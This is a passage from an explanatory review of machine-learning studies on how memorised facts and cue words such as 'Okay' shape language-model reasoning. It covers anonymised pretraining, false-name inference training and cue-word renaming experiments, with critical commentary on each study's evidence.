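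Gao and colleagues report improvements on many other tests, which they attribute to abstract thinking. Most of the larger model's gains are small. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one more correct answer. The clear exception is BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, where its score rose from 43.7% to 54.8%.

### Valid inferences with false conclusions

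Training examples can also keep real names but make the statements false. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for inference questions, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model may accept a conclusion because it has memorized that conclusion as a fact. For example, "George Bush lives in Texas" doesn't imply that he is a politician from Texas, but a model that has memorized that he is one may answer that it does.

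The training data comes from an entailment graph, a network of rules about which statements imply which others. Software extracts the rules from news articles by looking for phrases that describe the same people and places. For example, if a person was assassinated in a place, that person died there. The researchers then fill in random names of the right type, which gives "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and "Steve Jobs died in London". Both sentences are false, but the second follows from the first, so the model has to judge the inference and can't rely on memory.

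They fine-tuned four models on 5,500 valid inferences and 5,500 invalid ones. To measure the influence of memory, they took existing questions and replaced the first sentence with one that almost never implies the second. They asked each model which conclusions it believed, then calculated

bias = P(yes | believed) − P(yes | not believed).

A model that did not use its memory would score about 0. The table also gives the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of overall performance. It combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of valid inferences it finds, across all confidence thresholds.

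| Model | Bias (points) | Performance, original names | Performance, other well-known names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 26.04 → 7.58 | 69.25 → 71.49 | 61.04 → 68.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.98 → 13.0 | 69.78 → 72.82 | 59.96 → 72.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.12 → 5.99 | 66.87 → 73.69 | 59.05 → 70.96 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.20 → 8.34 | 77.40 → 77.46 | 69.55 → 76.71 |

Asking the untrained models to reason step by step also reduced the bias, but by less, and it lowered their overall performance.

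Unlike CAPT's results, these improvements don't depend on rewriting a question before the model sees it. The trained models judged inferences better even when the text used real names, including ones that made the statements false. Before training, the models did worse with well-known names than with obscure ones, presumably because they had memorized more facts that conflicted with the text. After training, this difference almost disappeared for Llama-3-8B, which scored 70.96 with well-known names and 71.27 with obscure ones.

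The test with replaced names closely resembles the training data, because both insert random names of the same type into short statements. The scores with original names are better evidence that the models learned something general. Those scores rose by 2 to 7 points for the three smaller models but not for Llama-3-70B. On SNLI, a set of inference questions that mostly contain no names, scores changed by less than one point in either direction.

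Cheng and colleagues compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the improvement may come from practising 11,000 inferences, regardless of the names in them. Training another copy on the same inferences with the true names from the news articles would show how much the false statements contributed. The same uncertainty applies to the study with swapped passages.

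## Training corpora with names removed or cue words renamed

Models learn to connect names with facts during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, before developers fine-tune them. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) remove the names before pretraining, so that the model has little to connect the facts to. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) keep the names but rename everyday words, such as "okay", that can affect whether a model reasons at all.

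### Pretraining without names

The method of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Software tags eleven kinds of name in the training text, including people, places, organisations, products and events. It leaves numbers and dates alone.
2. A program replaces each name with its type and a number, such as PERSON74. A name keeps its label throughout one document, but the same label can stand for someone else in the next.
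3. The researchers train a model from scratch on the result.
4. When someone uses the model, the program anonymises the question and any accompanying text in the same way, then puts the real names back into the answer.

A model trained on the sentence "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" can learn where Obama was born, but if labels replace both names, it can learn only that people are born in places.

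Some facts can still be linked to the people they describe. The researchers checked 50 documents by hand and estimate that the software misses 10% to 13% of names. They expect these to be mostly rare names, which are linked to few facts. The software also doesn't group different mentions of one person, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" get different labels. A description such as "the 44th President" identifies Obama without naming him, and pronouns reveal a person's gender.

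Cohen and colleagues trained five models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia and from the CNN and Daily Mail stories that Hermann and colleagues had anonymised in 2015. They also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 10 and 20 billion tokens of more varied text. For each model, they trained a standard version in the same way on the original text. They then fine-tuned both versions on each test's training questions, using anonymised questions for the model without names.

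The table shows the 1.7-billion-parameter pair after 20 billion tokens. FEVER tests whether a model can tell if evidence supports a claim, and HaluBench tests whether it can tell if an answer is faithful to a text.

| Test | Standard model | Model without names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAMA (simple facts), from memory | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD, from memory | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, text supplied | 38.9 | 45.6 |
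| SQuAD, text supplied | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions, text supplied | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| FEVER | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| HaluBench | 70.4 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 66.7 | 71.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

The model without names lost almost all of its factual recall and did better on everything else. The other pairs show the same pattern.

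### Does forgetting explain the gains?

The loss of recall may partly come from the test if its questions were also anonymised, because nobody can answer "Where was PERSON74 born?" from memory. But in another comparison, the researchers continued a standard model's pretraining on anonymised text, and it still answered 28.5% of the questions from memory, which it could hardly have done if names had been removed from the questions. If that comparison used ordinary questions throughout, the 2.9% scored by the model that had never trained on names reflects missing knowledge.

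The researchers attribute the gains on supplied text to the missing facts, which make the model rely more on that text. The same comparison casts doubt on this, because continued training raised the average score on supplied text by 3.7 points while lowering recall only from 34.1% to 28.5%. The model trained without names from the start gained 5.0 points. Most of the gain therefore didn't require much forgetting, though the extra training may have contributed.

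Cohen and colleagues also trained a model on text with the original names replaced by random names of the same type. This hides the true facts too, but it raised the score on Natural Questions by only 2.4 points, while labels raised it by 9.2. The random names may have made the documents incoherent and so limited what the model could learn from them.

The labels may make reading easier, because they show each entity's type and the model can output each one as a single token instead of spelling out a name. In the main tests, only the models trained without names had this help. In one FEVER example, the claim is that the actor who played Jack in *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. In the anonymised evidence, PERSON442 played PERSON286 and was born in GPE861. The anonymised claim also contains GPE861 but keeps the name "Jack", and nothing identifies Jack as PERSON286. The model correctly answered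 "true", perhaps just because the place labels matched. Fine-tuning and testing a standard model on anonymised passages would show how much the labels help.

Replacing names in the test questions can't explain all the gains, because many commonsense questions contain no names. For example, "How do you show that you are agreeing with someone?" is identical in both versions of the test. The models trained on text without names did better in all seven pairs on all three reasoning tests, usually by about five points. One possible reason is that a small model has limited capacity and can use more of it for general patterns if it isn't memorising facts about people. Cohen and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

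One of the paper's reasoning examples is less convincing. The question is whether a microwave would heat a brick faster than a glass of water. The paper presents the model's answer of "no" as a success, but the software had replaced "microwave" with PRODUCT195, so the question no longer identified the appliance.

### Declining to answer

The models trained without names also declined questions more often. When a search program supplied five Wikipedia passages for each question, the version trained on 10 billion tokens declined 19% of Natural Questions and scored 44.9%, while its counterpart trained with names declined 11% and scored 35.7%. The paper doesn't report how many of the declined questions were unanswerable, so the model may simply have been more cautious.

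A test on LAMA gives better evidence. Each model could withhold answers to which it assigned a low probability. When the models without names did answer, they were right 59.0% of the time on average, compared with 41.6% for the standard models. They also answered slightly more of all the questions correctly (28.0% against 24.9%), which withholding more answers wouldn't achieve.

The results are harder to interpret when the model could choose whether to search. A model with almost no stored facts should search nearly every time, but this one searched on only 56% of the questions in Natural Questions. Yet it scored 44.9%, the same as when it always received passages. One explanation is that the score leaves out questions the model declined to answer, in which case declining more often could raise it.

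The score of the model trained without names fell less when evidence was incomplete. With complete passages, it scored 92.0% and the model trained with names scored 91.2%. The difference grew to 3.8 points when the researchers cut the passages short, and to 4.1 points when they added irrelevant or misleading sentences.

### Ordinary text with real names

It is unclear whether the gains hold on text that has not been anonymised. Cohen and colleagues gave a model trained on text without names five tests, each in an anonymised version and a version with real names. Real names lowered its FEVER score from 93.8 to 89.6 and changed its other scores by less than two points, so it can evidently handle ordinary text.

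But they report no standard model for comparison, and the scores don't match their main results. For example, the model got 69.2% on anonymised CommonsenseQA, while no model in the main results exceeds 48.3%. Comparing it with the standard models in the main results is also inconclusive. With real names, its score of 89.6 on FEVER is higher than all of theirs, but its 54.9 on HaluBench is lower than all of theirs.

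*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a method that keeps real names in the training text and includes database lookups, for instance of a person's birthplace. Training doesn't reward the model for predicting what a lookup returns, so the model learns to look facts up instead of memorising them. It was more accurate on facts than comparable standard models and did about as well at understanding language.

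### A word that starts a model reasoning

A model also learns from its corpus how texts that begin in a certain way tend to continue. Wang, Dravid and colleagues studied this in the base version of Olmo-3-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. It solved 42.2% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. When the researchers began each answer with a blank line and the word "Okay", it solved 77.9%, compared with 75.0% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Beginning with "Answer" lowered the base model's score to about 17%, and beginning with random words gave scores between 33% and 47%.

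The researchers call an opening such as "Okay" a cue. The word contains no advice about mathematics, but it opens 83% of the nearly 150,000 machine-written reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data, a selected mix of text used to train the model after its main pretraining. These examples typically work through a problem and check the result. To test whether "Okay" gets its effect from appearing with this kind of reasoning, the researchers edited the mix and retrained the model from the same starting point.

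The rename experiment changed every "okay" in the mix to "chicken". The redirect experiment made the same change and also gave the old word a new use, replacing the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer texts. A second pair of experiments used "Alright", which opens 6% of the reasoning examples. The rename changed "Alright" to "Duck", and the redirect also replaced "Answer:" with "Alright," on flashcards with one-letter answers.

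The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved. All scores are lower than before because these models trained on only a tenth of the usual mix and had a lower limit on answer length.

| Experiment | First word of the answer | Original mix | After renaming | After renaming and redirecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Okay" to "Chicken" | Model's own choice | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
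| | Okay | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| | Chicken | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Alright" to "Duck" | Model's own choice | 13.3 | 21.8 | 25.9 |
| | Alright | 31.5 | 37.1 | 6.5 |
| | Duck | 4.6 | 35.3 | 33.1 |

After renaming, "Chicken" worked about as well as "Okay" as a cue word. The model trained on the original mix had responded to "Chicken" by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. The retrained model continued with "let's see" and solved the given problem. It still used "chicken" for the bird or the food in other sentences. With the full mix, "Chicken" reached 76.9%, compared with 18.2% without the edit.

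"Okay" kept its effect even though the mid-training text no longer contained it. The word already improved accuracy at the end of pretraining, so the model had probably learned the association by then. It lost the effect only when the researchers associated it with something else. After that, a model that began with "Okay" would write an unrelated question and answer instead of solving the problem.

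The edits also raised accuracy when the model chose its own opening, but the study doesn't establish why. The researchers trained on each mix only once, so small differences in the table mean little, but the rise for "Chicken" and the collapse of "Okay" are far too large to be chance.

### What gives a word its effect

Similar experiments with SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model, suggest that the effect of renaming depends on the number of reasoning examples. When these made up 0.55% of the training text, renaming their openings raised the score with "Chicken" to 11.7%, still below the 19.0% with "Okay". When they made up 10%, the score was about 26% with either word.

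The effect of "Okay" also depended on its position. After the redirect, SmolLM3 solved 2.4% of the problems when the word followed a blank line, but 25.0% when it followed the marker that opens the model's reasoning. The redirect had changed what the word meant at the start of a paragraph, but not after that marker.

Words can also become cues by means other than direct pairing. "Hmm" opens only 13 of Olmo's reasoning examples, yet it worked almost as well as "Okay" (30.4% on the original mix). Before mid-training, the model already tended to continue "Hmm" with "I'm not sure what", so it may have grouped the word with others that introduce thinking aloud.

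Instructions can get their effect in the same way. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the training mix and put "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt. Accuracy with this instruction rose from 6.4% to 16.5%, close to the 14.9% with "Think step by step".

Reinforcement learning seems to improve Olmo's results largely by improving its openings. When the base model continued openings written by the reinforcement-trained model, it solved 77.7% of the problems. When the trained model continued the base model's openings, it solved 43.7%. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when* that reasoning models mostly use abilities their base models already have.

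### Removing an association or moving it

The two studies differ in what their replacements allow a model to learn. PERSON74 stands for different people in different documents, so a model can't use it to collect facts about one person. "Chicken" always replaced "okay", so the association moved to the new word. If a corpus called Einstein "Corvin Maldreth" everywhere, a model would presumably learn the same facts about Maldreth. Gui and Ji assigned their letters at random when fine-tuning to prevent much the same thing.

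Both studies also suggest that models keep much of what they have learned when words are removed late in training. "Okay" still worked after it was removed from the mid-training text, and a standard model kept five sixths of its factual recall after further training on anonymised text.

### Large deployed models

Neither study shows that removing names from training text would make large deployed models reason better, or that their reasoning depends on particular words. Cohen and colleagues trained models of at most 3 billion parameters on at most 20 billion tokens, while developers train large models on trillions of tokens. Even the released version of their 1-billion-parameter design scored higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests (68.5), than their own versions trained without names (65.8) or with them (64.4). A larger model trained on more text might be able to store facts without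 losing other abilities. A general assistant also needs stored facts when nobody supplies a document, and anonymising its input can remove useful information, as it did with the earnings calls.

The evidence on cues also comes from small models, and the effect varies even among them. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. In finished Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, beginning with "Okay" changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, but these models already solved about 96% of the problems and had little room to improve. Openings chosen for the Qwen3 base models lowered the finished models' accuracy by 7 to 10 points, so an unsuitable opening can still hurt a model that normally reasons well.

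Researchers at Columbia University found that telling a larger model, GPT-5.2, to think step by step raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 90.4% to 91.6%. This small gain doesn't show how the model learned to respond to the instruction. To find out, the researchers would have to edit the phrase in GPT-5.2's training data and retrain the model, as they did with Olmo.
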